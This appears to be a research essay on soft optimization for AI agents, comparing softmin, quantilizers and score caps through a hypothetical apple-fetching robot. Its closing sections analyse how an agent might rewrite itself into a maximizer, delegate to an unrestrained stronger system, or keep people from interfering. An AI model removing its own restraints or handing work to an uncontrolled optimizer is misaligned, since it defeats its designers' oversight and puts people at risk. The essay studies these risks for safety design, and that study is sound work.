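In the fourteen-apple week, an agent that strictly minimizes SEA, the score meant to discourage extremes, harvests six on day one. All thirteen actions, from eating six apples to harvesting six, keep the target within reach that day, so each qualifies as either candidate and the mixing step makes no difference. The agent therefore takes each action with its softmin probability.

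| | Uniform | η = 1 | η = 10 | Strict minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest six | 7.7% | 11.3% | 43.5% | 100% |
| Harvest five or six | 15.4% | 22.1% | 69.7% | 100% |
| Harvest two | 7.7% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Eat six | 7.7% | 4.2% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Divergence from uniform, in nats | 0 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 2.56 |

At η = 1, the agent behaves almost as if it had no safety score. It harvests six slightly more often than a uniform draw would, and it still eats six apples one day in 24, which doesn't help with the errand. At η = 10, it has mostly stopped eating apples, but it now harvests five or six more than two thirds of the time. Softmin limits how much the bad score matters but keeps its ranking. SEA ranks the moderate choice of two apples a day fifth, so no η makes it the most likely.

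### Softmin also minimizes something

A critic could object that softmin is still optimization, and in a precise sense this is right. Let p* be the softmin distribution. Expanding the Kullback-Leibler divergence between any distribution p and p* gives

E_p[L] + (1/β) × KL(p, b) = −(1/β) × log Z + (1/β) × KL(p, p*).

The left side is the expected score plus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The first term on the right side does not depend on p, and the second is zero only if p equals p*. Softmin is therefore the only minimizer of the left side.

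*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) uses this identity to model decision-makers who pay a cost for changing their behaviour. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes β as the conversion factor between that cost and the utility or loss. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) shows that this penalty is the only measure of divergence for which the formula's lower limit (−log Z for β = 1) holds for every possible score and softmin always reaches it.

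The identity also supports the critic, because it implies that softmin has the lowest expected score of any distribution that diverges equally far from the base by this measure. If the score is wrong, softmin therefore follows it as closely as a given amount of divergence allows.

However, the minimized quantity depends on the agent's own choice probabilities as well as on what happens in the world. Strict minimization usually leaves one plan or a mixture of two, whereas softmin spreads probability over all the plans and caps each plan's share. The SatisfIA team's working rules likewise forbid an agent to maximize a function of the state or history of the world, but allow it to optimize a function of its own policy, such as entropy.

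We also learn little about a rule from the fact that it is optimal for something. One commenter on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that almost every sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal for some robust optimization problem, one where the agent guards against the worst case. The commenter thinks the important question is which of these problems designers want to solve.

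### It matters how one counts actions

With a uniform base, the result depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose walking to the market scores 0.2 and stripping the neighbour's tree scores 0.8. With η = 2, the robot strips the tree 12% of the time. If the designer instead lists ten ways to strip the tree, one for each branch the robot could start from, and each scores 0.8, the robot strips it 57% of the time. If the designer lists one way to strip the tree and ten routes to the market, the robot strips it 1.3% of the time. A strict minimizer would walk in all three cases.

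The cap still holds here, but it permits almost anything. It is relative to the base probability of stripping the tree, which rose from 1/2 to 10/11 when the designer split the action.

Pitis (2026) explains this sensitivity in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* by deriving this kind of rule from a few axioms. The main one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the relative odds of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values. Pitis finds this compelling for separate actions but notes that it fails for redundant or similar ones. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) divides the same action space into 9 and then 49 actions, and reports that policies of this type move closer to uniform as the number of actions increases.

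Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring randomness over the states that actions lead to, so that ten actions with the same effect count as one. A designer using softmin could similarly give "strip the tree" a fixed share of the base probability and divide it among the ten versions. The robot would go back to stripping the tree 12% of the time. But someone has to decide which actions count as the same, and in a real household no two actions have exactly the same effect. Learning the base distribution from people's behaviour avoids the counting problem, because splitting an action into finer versions also splits how often people take it.

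### One extreme score flattens the rest

The automatic temperature causes its own problem because it depends on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose the robot has three plans and η = 5. Walking scores 0.02, stripping the tree 0.4 and breaking into a shop 0.7. The robot then walks 94% of the time and breaks into the shop 0.6% of the time.

Adding a fourth plan, which floods the street and scores 50, increases the range from 0.68 to about 50. β therefore falls by a factor of more than 70, and the first three plans become almost equally likely. The robot walks 34% of the time, strips the tree 33% and breaks into the shop 32%. It floods the street only 0.2% of the time, but adding that option makes it about fifty times as likely to break into the shop.

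With a fixed β, adding a fourth plan would not change the odds between walking and burglary. The automatic setting breaks the independence axiom, so Pitis's justification does not extend to it. The automatic rule can also magnify small differences. If three plans score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, it treats them like scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the differences may be pure noise.

Designers can reduce the problem by capping the score in advance. If every score above 1 counts as 1, the robot in the example walks 85% of the time and breaks into the shop about 3% of the time. But plans that score above the cap all count as equally bad, so designers have to set it above the harms they want the robot to tell apart.

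### Who chooses η?

The SatisfIA team asks for "sufficient" randomization without saying how much that is. Designers can't determine this from the safety score alone, because the expected score at a single decision never rises as β increases, so the agent seems to get safer all the way to strict minimization. Pitis restates the corresponding result for returns over many steps.

The cap offers a partial answer. Suppose designers test the score on ordinary plans and find that it understates harm by 0.01 on average, counting overstatements as zero. Under softmin, the average understatement is then at most 0.01 × e^η, so designers who will tolerate 0.05 can set η to log 5, about 1.6. The bound depends on the test having found the rare plans with enormous errors.

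*soft optimization makes the value target bigger* extends this idea to an agent that has a probability distribution over what people might value and a tested limit on how badly that distribution performs on ordinary plans. Dividing the limit by q gives a limit for the plans the agent draws. The agent then picks the lottery with the best guaranteed value across every set of values within that limit, so it can optimize harder when the distribution is better tested. A generic score such as disordering potential doesn't include a distribution over values, so designers would have to build one first.

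A reader of that post worries that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly more, since each increase does little damage, and may notice only after they have gone too far. The author agrees, but expects people to be somewhat less tempted to change a limit derived from test results than one chosen by hand.

### Why a cap differs from an average penalty

Softmin minimizes the score plus a penalty on average divergence, and Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. From any heavy-tailed distribution, they construct another with an arbitrarily high average and a divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. They do this by making extremely rare high values more likely, but still rare.

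In the earlier power-law example, the score understates harm by more than x with probability 1/x². A small shift in the agent's choices can then lower the average score by about 20 points without making the agent any safer. It would be enough to raise either the probability of plans with an understatement above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, or the probability of plans with an understatement above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000.

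| | Plans beyond 1,000 | Plans beyond 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Largest increase in any plan's probability | 10,000 times | 10,000,000 times |

The second change has little effect on the average penalty because the plans involved remain so unlikely. A cap on the ratio prevents both changes. With η = 5, softmin can make a one-in-a-million plan at most 148 times likelier, or about one in 7,000.

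Rényi divergences, in the middle row, are a family of measures that give more weight to large ratios as their order rises. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the family connects the two approaches, since order 1 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which softmin caps. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite in cases where a limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence does not. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to the reward they treated as the true one.

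Average penalties do work when the proxy's error is bounded. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the error stays within a range of width M, a divergence of D nats can change the average error by at most M × √(D/2). On day one of the apple harvest, that limit is 15% of the range for η = 1 and 74% for η = 10. The heavy-tailed case may also be less common than the theorem suggests. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a language reward model scores unusually highly. Using the best result 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats of divergence for a gain of roughly 0.02 points.

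The automatic temperature, rather than the penalty, protects softmin against heavy tails. With β fixed at 1, a plan that scores −38 is e^13, or about 440,000, times more likely to be chosen than one that scores −25, so a single huge error nearly determines the choice and softmin behaves like strict minimization. The automatic setting lowers β as the range of scores widens, which flattens the probabilities. The same flattening made the burglary more likely, but it helps against heavy tails.

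Softmin does make the score less useful. In the earlier model with 1,000 plans, where an average plan has a harm of 0, a strict minimizer reaches −2.3 when errors are normally distributed, while softmin with η = 5 reaches only about −0.55. With the heavy-tailed errors, softmin's expected harm is about −0.12, only slightly better than a random draw, but it picks the plan whose error most understates its harm roughly 8% of the time instead of always. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves a related result for a randomized selection rule designed to protect private data. With normally distributed errors, the error of the selected answer stays bounded however many candidates there are, whereas it grows without limit if the system always takes the best-scoring one.

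## Is it better to accept any plan that is safe enough?

A threshold on the safety score is hard to set, but it can work better than strict minimization or softmin, as long as ordinary harmless plans pass it and the agent picks among the passing plans at random. Softmin always gives an openly dangerous plan some chance of being picked, whereas a threshold can rule it out. Random choice also means that a plan with a misleadingly low score is no more likely to be picked than any other passing plan.

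### Absolute and relative caps

An absolute cap accepts every plan that scores at or below a fixed number. Suppose again that walking to the market scores 0.02, stripping the neighbour's tree 0.4 and breaking into a shop 0.7. With a cap of 0.1, the robot walks. If the road is closed, no plan passes, and the robot has to leave the task undone or ask someone.

A relative cap moves with the scores. The filter that the SatisfIA team describes keeps the plans that score at most

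lowest score + 0.1 × (highest score − lowest score).

For the three plans this cut-off is 0.088, so the robot walks. If the road is closed, the cut-off rises to 0.43 and the robot strips the tree, because a relative cap always lets at least one plan through. The cut-off also depends on plans that the agent would never choose. Adding the plan that floods the street, which scores 50, raises the cut-off to about 5. All three original plans then pass, and a robot that picks among them at random breaks into the shop one time in three. The filter can also be too strict. If the plans score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the cut-off is 0.5002, so only one plan passes and the filter amounts to strict minimization.

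Stuart Armstrong's blog post *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* draws the same distinction for agents that pursue an objective. Satisficers and low-impact agents have an absolute limit on how far they pursue it, while quantilizers have a relative one, since they choose at random from a fixed share of the options.

### Several criteria at once

With several safety scores, designers can apply one cap after another. If the caps are absolute, the order doesn't matter, because the same plans pass all of them either way. With relative caps it can matter a lot:

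| Plan | Disruption | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Take the bus | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Strip the neighbour's tree | 0.90 | 0 |

If the robot filters by disruption first, the cut-off is 0.18, which leaves walking and the bus. Filtering those two by length leaves the bus. If it filters by length first, the cut-off is 0.05 and only the tree passes.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives each objective an absolute threshold. Its agent replaces each objective with the smaller of its value and its threshold, then maximizes the objectives in order of importance. For a safety score where lower is safer, this means counting every score below the cap as equal to the cap and then minimizing. All plans under the cap tie, so the next criterion decides among them. If no plan gets under the cap, the agent strictly minimizes the safety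 score, and the later criteria hardly matter.

These chains are also hard to plan with. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note that earlier learning methods for such chains were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which lets a planner work backwards from the end of an episode, doesn't apply. Some of these methods could fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a different algorithm.

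Designers can instead merge the scores with CES, a formula from economics that the SatisfIA team considers, and lower its parameter ρ to limit trade-offs. Suppose the two criteria have equal weights, plan A scores 0 on one and 0.9 on the other, and plan B scores 0.5 on both.

| ρ | Combined score of A | Combined score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0 (the limit, a geometric mean) | 0.68 | 0.5 |
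| −1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| minus infinity (worst score) | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum favours A, and any ρ below about 0.78 favours B. At the bottom of the table, only the worst score counts. A plan that scores 0.5 and 0 therefore ties with one that scores 0.5 on both, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better plan.

Neither method helps with harm that none of the scores measure. Neth notes the same limit for machine-learning systems that must do well on several proxies at once.

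### What picks from the plans that pass?

A standard objection to satisficing agents is that a cap rules out unacceptable plans but doesn't help choose among the acceptable ones. If the cap limits damage to lawns, it allows the robot to walk to the market, walk there by way of the next town, or hire ten strangers to go.

The robot's behavior then depends on details of its search that nobody may have thought about. If the search generates short plans first and the robot takes the first one that passes, it is roughly minimizing plan length, with the problems described earlier. If a programmer adds a tie-break such as lowest cost, the robot minimizes cost. The cap stops the robot from maximizing the safety score, but the robot can easily end up optimizing some other quantity instead.

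The agent can choose at random among the plans that pass the cap by drawing from the base distribution until one passes. If a share p of the base distribution passes, every passing plan becomes 1/p times as likely as before. If 95% of plans pass, the rule removes the worst 5% and changes little else. If only one plan in 1,000 passes, that plan becomes 1,000 times as likely, and the agent is effectively minimizing again. Designers who set an absolute cap therefore don't know in advance how strongly the agent will select, whereas a quantilizer fixes the strength of selection.

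### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes them as a formal version of satisficing, and as a compromise between a maximizer and a human if the base distribution reflects how likely people are to take each action. Taylor's agents rank actions by how well they serve an objective. With an aspiration already taking care of the task, an agent can rank the acceptable plans by safety score instead:

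1. Sort the plans from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Go down the list until the base probabilities add up to q.
3. Draw one of these plans, each with its base probability divided by q.

If several plans tie at the cut-off, they can share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

The safety guarantee comes from capping each plan's probability at D/q, where D is its base probability. Plans above the cut-off have exactly D/q, those at the cut-off have at most that, and the rest have zero. By the same argument as for softmin's cap of e^η, expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, provided that harm is never negative. An agent that draws from the safest-looking tenth therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as one that draws from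 the base distribution, however bad the score is. For the safest-looking hundredth, the factor is 100.

The quantilizer is also the best rule with this kind of guarantee. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution D does, it breaks the guarantee when all the harm lies in that plan. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep each plan's probability at or below D/q. The quantilizer has the lowest expected score within that limit because it gives the lowest-scoring plans the maximum allowed probability first.

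The difference from softmin can be large. Take the earlier model with 1,000 plans, in which an average plan has a harm of 0 and lower is safer:

| Rule | Expected harm, normal errors | Expected harm, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strict minimization | −2.3 | −0.08 |
| Softmin, η = 5 | −0.55 | −0.12 |
| Lowest tenth | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Quantilizing does about twice as well as this softmin rule with normal errors and about six times as well with heavy-tailed ones.

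An approximate quantilizer is easy to build if designers can sample from the base distribution. The agent draws 1,000 plans, scores them and picks one of the lowest-scoring 100 at random. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Drawing ten plans and keeping the lowest-scoring one has the same limit, because a plan can't win unless it is among the ten draws. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Small values of q require many samples. To find plans in the best billionth, the agent would need to draw about a billion.

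### When the guarantee is worth little

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by raising the rate of another terminal illness. If the base distribution makes that strategy very unlikely, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, even if the objective ranks it highly. If the base distribution is uniform over everything the system could do, the strategy might be common.

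The guarantee also treats harm as a quantity that is never negative, so it ignores hidden benefits. Suppose one errand in ten prevents an accident that would cost €100, and another one in ten causes one. These effects cancel out under the base distribution. If the plans that cause accidents happen to have the lowest scores, an agent that draws from the lowest tenth causes an accident every time. Its expected damage is €100, which is ten times the base distribution's €10, as the bound allows, but it has lost the benefits that offset the damage.

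Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this matters. Carey splits an agent's performance into an explicit part, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part, which they left out. The analysis assumes the implicit part averages at least −k under the base distribution.

- If the implicit part can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good, a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any rule. In the simplest case, where the implicit part is never positive, the loss from it is at most k/q.
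- If it can be arbitrarily good and only boundedly bad, either full optimization or copying the base distribution has the best guarantee.
- If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee at all.

Carey suggests in the blog post *When to use quantilization* that the last case fits fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects can spread so widely. Fetching apples is presumably closer to the first case.

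The post also covers agents that maximize a single sum of usefulness and similarity to the base distribution. Such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action, so its possible loss has no limit when there are very many actions. The same applies to an agent that strictly minimizes a weighted sum of safety scores, one of which is deviation from a default policy. Including human behaviour in the score doesn't protect against this loss the way sampling from that behaviour does.

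### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with few bits?

Some critics argue that quantilizing hardly differs from maximizing with a limited output. They consider the case where the base distribution consists of random computer programs, each of which describes a strategy.

First, a maximizer limited to strategies with descriptions of at most n bits has fewer than 2^(n+1) descriptions to choose from. A uniform draw from those descriptions therefore picks the maximizer's choice with probability at least 2^−(n+1). A quantilizer that samples from the top q = 2^−(n+1) of this distribution does just as well as the maximizer.

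Second, a position on a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution can specify a strategy. About one in every 1/q entries belongs to the best fraction q, so the first such entry probably appears within a few multiples of 1/q entries. Stating its position takes about log2(1/q) bits, plus a constant for describing how to generate the list. A maximizer that can output this many bits matches the quantilizer.

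If that is right, a quantilizer is about as safe as a maximizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. The critics think such limits are inadequate for controlling a very capable system, so they reject quantilizers too.

However, the equivalence covers only how well the agent does on its objective, not how much harm it does along the way. The maximizer always chooses the highest-scoring strategy, while the quantilizer chooses it with at most 1/q times its base probability. If that strategy exploits an error in the score, the maximizer exploits the error every time. The argument also assumes that short programs are common in the base distribution, but people rarely run errands by writing a program to plan them.

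The objection is more convincing when q is very small. Drawing from the safest-looking tenth of plans applies only 3.3 bits of selection. But people may want an AI system to find plans that a human would come up with only once in a billion tries. That requires about 30 bits, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the base distribution's harm.

### A thousand plans

For example, an agent might have 1,000 acceptable plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. One is a loophole that scores 0 but does serious harm. Another 949 are harmless and score 0.3, and the last 50 are openly harmful and score 1.

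- **Strict minimization** always picks the loophole, so the chance of harm is 100%.
- **A uniform draw** picks a harmful plan 51 times in 1,000, or 5.1%.
- **Softmin with β = 5** gives the loophole a weight of 1, each harmless plan e^−1.5 = 0.223 and each openly harmful plan e^−5 = 0.0067. The weights add up to 1 + 211.8 + 0.3 = 213.1, and harmful plans account for 1.34 of that, or 0.6%.
- **Softmin with β = 20** gives each harmless plan a weight of only 0.0025, so the total is 3.35. The loophole has a weight of 1, which is 30%.
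- **The lowest tenth** has room for 100 plans. The loophole takes one place and harmless plans take the other 99, so the chance of harm is 1%.
- **An absolute cap of 0.5** lets 950 plans through, one of them the loophole, for a chance of about 0.1%.
- **A relative cap at a tenth of the score range** has its cut-off at 0.1. Only the loophole passes, so the chance of harm is 100%.

The last result shows a risk in the SatisfIA filter. The team recommends softmin for the final choice, but its randomness can't help when the filter leaves only one plan. Any relative cap that allows at least 30% but less than 100% of the range would do as well as the absolute cap.

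The absolute cap does best here because the example suits it, with a wide gap between harmless and openly harmful plans and a cap inside that gap. The picture changes with other assumptions:

- **Many loopholes:** 50 plans are loopholes, 900 are harmless and 50 are openly harmful, with the same scores as before.
- **A harder errand:** the original 1,000 plans, but every harmless plan now scores 0.6, perhaps because the road is closed and each detour disturbs someone.
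- **A dangerous task:** one loophole, only ten harmless plans with a score of 0.3, and 989 openly harmful ones.

| Chance of harm | Original | Many loopholes | Harder errand | Dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict minimization, or the relative cap | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 5.1% | 10% | 5.1% | 99% |
| Softmin, β = 5 | 0.6% | 20% | 2.8% | 77% |
| Softmin, β = 20 | 30% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
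| Lowest tenth | 1% | 50% | 1% | 90% |
| Absolute cap of 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 100% | 9.1% |

With many loopholes, a uniform draw is safer than softmin or the lowest tenth. On the harder errand, the fixed cap of 0.5 excludes every harmless plan and leaves only the loophole, so it does as badly as strict minimization. The lowest tenth isn't affected, because it depends only on the order of the scores. On the dangerous task, the lowest tenth fails because there aren't enough safe plans to fill it, so 89 of its 100 plans are openly harmful.

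Strict minimization looks bad in every column because each one contains a loophole. If the original loophole were harmless and scored 0.3 like the others, strict minimization, the cap and the lowest tenth would never cause harm.

Designers can combine the two kinds of limit. The agent draws at random from the plans under the absolute cap, but asks a human if those plans make up less than a tenth of the base distribution. This rule never makes a plan more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, and it lets the agent decline a task. The agent acts as it would under the cap alone in the first two columns and asks for help in the last two. Asking is overcautious on the harder errand, since 949 harmless plans are available.

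Designers could also base the cap on a plan they have already checked, such as an ordinary trip to the market. The cap would be whatever that trip would score today. On the harder errand, the cap then rises to 0.6 and the chance of harm falls back to 0.1%. But someone has to have checked a suitable plan for each kind of task.

Another option is to reject plans that look too good. If the agent discards the lowest-scoring 1% and draws from the next 9%, it never picks the loophole in the original example. With 50 loopholes, it discards ten and still does harm 44% of the time. According to one answer to the LessWrong question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the ordinary quantilizer is optimal if designers know only that the score is close to the truth on average under the base distribution. If the score's accuracy falls faster than that towards the extreme,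 discarding the extreme can be better.

### How conservative should the agent be?

Each of these rules has a setting that someone must choose, and in his post on partial maximisers, Armstrong argues that there is no principled way to choose it. A quantilizer with q near 0 behaves like a maximizer, and one with q = 1 samples from the base distribution. Performance is probably best somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. In one possible world, performance might collapse below a certain q, while in another a much lower q might be safe. Designers can't fully specify what they want, so they can't work out how performance depends on q in their own world.

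With the 1,000 plans, the best q can differ greatly between tasks. In the original example, the chance of harm is lowest at q = 95%, where the quantilizer removes exactly the openly harmful plans. On the dangerous task, it is lowest at q = 1.1%, which leaves only the loophole and the ten harmless plans. Using 1.1% in the original example would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 9%, and using 95% on the dangerous task would make harm almost certain.

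*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' Law, about limiting an agent's capabilities. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little information designers can provide, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present. The result proves that a useful middle range of capability exists, but not where it is.

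*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives the best setting for an absolute cap under simplifying assumptions. Its agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. If q states out of |S| have corrupted rewards, δ = 1 − √(q/|S|) gives the best guarantee. On a safety score from 0 (safest) to 1, this is a cap of √(q/|S|), which is 0.03 for one corrupted state in 1,000 and 0.22 for fifty. A looser cap admits worse ordinary states, while a stricter one makes corrupted states a larger share of those that pass. The formula depends on the number of corrupted states, which designers don't know.

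One reader of Armstrong's post suggests that critical values should show up as a large gap in the scores. This works in the original example, where the widest gap is between 0.3 and 1. It fails on the harder errand, where the widest gap is between the loophole's 0 and the harmless plans' 0.6, so a cap placed in that gap would accept only the loophole.

Carey's bound offers a more systematic answer if the safety score is an estimate of harm. As in the calculation for softmin's η, let k be the average amount by which the score understates harm under the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected harm is then at most

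average score of the plans it draws from + k/q.

The designers can choose the q that makes this bound smallest. In the original example, a loophole with a harm of 1 gives k = 0.001. The bound is then 1.0 for strict minimization, 0.37 for q = 1%, 0.307 for q = 10%, 0.301 for q = 95% and 0.336 for a uniform draw, so the designers would choose 95%, which gives the smallest bound. On the dangerous task, with the same k, they would choose 1.1% for the same reason.

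As with softmin, however, the result depends on how good the test is. If the designers check 100 of the 1,000 plans, they miss the single loophole 90% of the time and conclude that k is zero. The formula then leads them to strict minimization, the worst possible choice. They can avoid this by allowing for loopholes they could have missed. After checking 100 plans without finding a loophole, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of plans are loopholes, so they could set k to 0.03. In the original example, the formula still gives 95%. On the dangerous task, the smallest bound is now about 1.02, no better than the harm of an openly harmful plan, so the agent should decline the task.

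## Does the restraint survive many steps and delegation?

Softmin and quantilizers limit a single decision. A household robot makes thousands of decisions, each starting from the state the last one left, and in any of them it could delegate its work to a system without such limits.

### Caps multiply and risks add up

Softmin with the automatic temperature makes no action more than e^η times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Step probabilities multiply, so the cap for a sequence of T actions is e^(ηT). With η = 0.5, a single action can become at most 1.65 times as likely, but a sequence of 20 actions can become up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. A sequence that the base distribution produces once in 100,000 episodes could occur in up to 22% of them. The aspiration algorithm draws twice per step, which raises the cap over the same 20 steps to about 485 million.

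Quantilizing step by step has the same weakness. Suppose people who look after a neighbour's plants randomly skip the watering one day in ten, and the safety score is plan length, which favours skipping. A robot that draws each day from the lowest-scoring tenth of that day's options skips every time, and after 20 days the plants are dead. People skip single days fairly often, but they would skip 20 in a row with probability 10^−20.

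If the robot instead draws a single plan from the lowest-scoring tenth of all 20-day plans, it usually skips four or five days. The probability that it skips all 20 is at most 10^−19.

Openly dangerous actions cause the opposite problem, because softmin always gives them some probability. Suppose the robot has 32 options at every step. One is dangerous and has the worst score, and the other 31 are harmless and tie for the best. With η = 3, the robot picks the dangerous one 0.16% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, it has about an 80% chance of picking it at least once.

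Raising η to about 8 would bring that chance down to 1%, but could make an action that wrongly looks safe up to 3,200 times as likely at each step. Holding the cap for the whole sequence at e^5, or 148, would require an η of 0.005 per step, and the robot would then choose almost uniformly and be practically certain to do something dangerous. Designers can look for an η that balances the two risks at a single decision, but over 1,000 steps both risks are much larger and no setting keeps both low.

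An absolute cap on the score removes the openly dangerous action at every step, but the risk from loopholes still accumulates. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the cap of 0.5 let only one loophole through, but the robot has a 65% chance of picking it at least once over 1,000 errands.

### Randomizing once instead of at every step

Softmin or quantilizing over whole plans solves the multiplication problem, because the cap then applies once, however long the plan is. The difficulty is the number of plans, which in the apple harvest grows from 62.7 million for a week to about 2.6 × 10^33 for a month. There are even more policies that react to chance events, because each must specify an action for every situation.

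The agent doesn't have to list all the plans if it can sample from the base distribution, but it has to discard most of the samples to meet its aspiration. Only one in 65 random weeks ends with exactly fourteen apples, so the agent discards an average of 64 samples for each one it keeps. Longer tasks with several targets could easily push that ratio into the millions.

A faster method works if harm is a sum of penalties for the states the agent passes through. The linear program that finds the lowest-scoring acceptable policy uses the expected number of visits to each state. Designers can add a constraint that limits expected visits to each state to at most 1/q times the number under a base policy. Total expected harm over the whole episode is then at most 1/q times that of the base policy, and computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states. If no policy satisfies both this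 constraint and the aspiration, the program has no solution and the agent can decline the task.

The method protects the plants only if the state includes how many days they have gone without water. Each such fact multiplies the number of states, and a realistic household would need many such facts.

Even a cap on whole plans resets with each errand. This matters little if errands are independent, because expected harm then adds up, and a thousand errands do at most e^η times as much expected harm as a thousand errands under the base distribution. It matters when one errand changes which plans are available in the next, as when a robot acquires a key on Monday that makes a much worse plan possible on Tuesday.

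### Would the agent replace itself?

An agent that can change its own program could also remove its restraints. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer has an easy way to do so. Let U be the quantity the agent cares about. A maximizer of U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

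Unless others punish agents for being maximizers, a satisficer can reach its threshold at least as well by turning into a maximizer as by any plan it could carry out itself. If its own plan is complicated and rewriting its program is simple, rewriting is also easier. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless designers find very good criteria for banning this change.

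The inequality shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. One commenter on the post constructs a case where it has to. Sally wants an expected total of 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so Sally has to rewrite herself before the toss.

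Sally's problem is that she applies her threshold afresh at every decision. An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9. The SatisfIA algorithm also refuses it, by rescaling the aspiration as the feasibility interval changes. Before the toss, the interval runs from 8.5 to 9, so an aspiration of 9 is at the top. After a win, the interval runs from 9 to 10, so the aspiration rises to 10 and the agent holds out for 10 without changing its program.

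An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions. It is reflectively stable if it would not replace itself with, or build, an agent of a different kind. A common view in AI alignment is that satisficers are consistent but not stable, because a satisficer is as content to build a maximizer as another satisficer. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong argues that they are not even consistent, since in some situations a satisficer prefers to become a maximizer. Sally is an example. The SatisfIA algorithm avoids that failure, but this does not make it stable.

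An aspiration with an upper limit does offer some protection. *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, another of Armstrong's 2017 posts, considers agents that must keep an expected value within a range. Such an agent generally can't become a maximizer of the same quantity, because it would overshoot the range. If the household wants ten apples on average and the market allows 24, a robot that turned itself into an apple maximizer would buy too many.

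The protection has two gaps. Armstrong notes that the robot could still mix an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one, for example by becoming an apple maximizer with probability 5/12 and otherwise staying at home, which gives an average of exactly ten apples. It could also become, or build, a maximizer of something else, such as the probability that exactly ten apples arrive. Such a maximizer would meet the aspiration better than anything the robot could do itself.

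A commenter on the same post asks what would stop an agent from acquiring ever more resources to stay in the range with 99.999% probability instead of 99.9%. Armstrong answers that nothing prevents or requires this, because the aspiration concerns only the expected value. But if the agent strictly minimizes variance as a secondary criterion, it has to prefer 99.999%.

### Handing the work to a stronger optimizer

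Preventing an agent from editing its own program would not be enough, because it could write a new one or instruct an existing system. Another commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers this the real problem. Building a maximizing helper that gathers resources is often a simple and effective way to meet a target, and the helper may continue after the agent has met its target.

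Suppose the robot could tell a very capable AI system to make sure that exactly ten apples arrive. For an agent with an aspiration, the secondary criterion determines how attractive such a plan is.

- **Plan length:** the plan takes one command, fewer than walking to the market.
- **Disruption:** sending a message changes almost nothing in the house. If the score covers only the time until the apples arrive, it leaves out whatever the system does afterwards.
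- **Variance:** the stronger the system, the more certain the ten apples, so the score improves with the system's power.
- **Disordering potential:** a system that pursues its target predictably adds no uncertainty, and if it also keeps people from interfering, it lowers the score.
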